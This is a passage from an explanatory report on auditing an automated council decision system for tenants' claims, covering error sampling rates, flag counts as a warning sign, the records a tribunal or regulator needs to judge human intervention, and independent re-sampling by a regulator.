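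How often to check depends on how fast the council wants to notice a change. Suppose it investigates whenever the monthly sample contains ten or more errors. If the usual number is five, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 31 months. If an update doubles the errors that (b) misses to 200, the council has a 54% chance of noticing in the first month and a 79% chance by the end of the second. That may be too slow for people who are losing their homes, so the council should test updates before they go live. The AEPD's guide recommends that organisations keep control over when updates go live.

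The number of flags gives a faster but cruder warning. If claims stay much the same, chance will rarely move the number more than about 60 from 875, so a fall to 700 needs an explanation. A steady number is less informative, because the decider may have started to make mistakes that (b) doesn't detect.

### Records that a court or regulator could use

Suppose the tenant challenges the refusal at a tribunal, and the council says that a caseworker could have stopped it. The log shows that the AI checker passed the file at 23:40 and that the letter went out at midnight. It doesn't show whether anyone was on duty, could see the file or had the power to hold the letter.

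Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can't be used to answer a question unless it records the facts the answer depends on. For human intervention, those facts are whether a person had the authority to intervene at the time and enough time to use it. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help if nobody recorded these facts. The argument is conceptual, and Janssen has not yet reported results from a planned test with expert panels. He also accepts that a log can contain all the required entries and still be false.

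For each decision, the council would need to keep at least:

- the documents, software versions and settings that each system used, and what each concluded;
- the reason why the file did or did not go to a person;
- who that person was, what she could see and change, when she opened the file and when the decision took effect;
- what she concluded before and after seeing the AI's output, and any evidence she obtained.

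The AEPD's guide adds that organisations should be able to rerun a decision, which means also keeping the intermediate data and any random settings. An expert could then find out whether (b) passed the tenant's file because of the loan or because of an error that a second run would have avoided.

Records of single cases can't show whether the whole arrangement works. A regulator also needs the monthly flag counts, the method for drawing the random sample, the errors found in that sample for each group, the outcomes of appeals and the dates of updates. The council may have good reason to keep some of this from the public, because a claimant who knew exactly what triggers a flag could try to avoid it. German law likewise allows tax authorities to withhold the details of their risk software if publication could endanger lawful taxation. But that doesn't justify withholding the details from the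 regulator, or the estimated number of missed errors from the public.

Instead of relying on the council's figures, the regulator can also draw its own 456 files from those that no caseworker opened, telephone the claimants and work out the decisions again. If it finds 15 errors where the council has been reporting five, either the checker has got worse or the council's auditors have been missing errors too.
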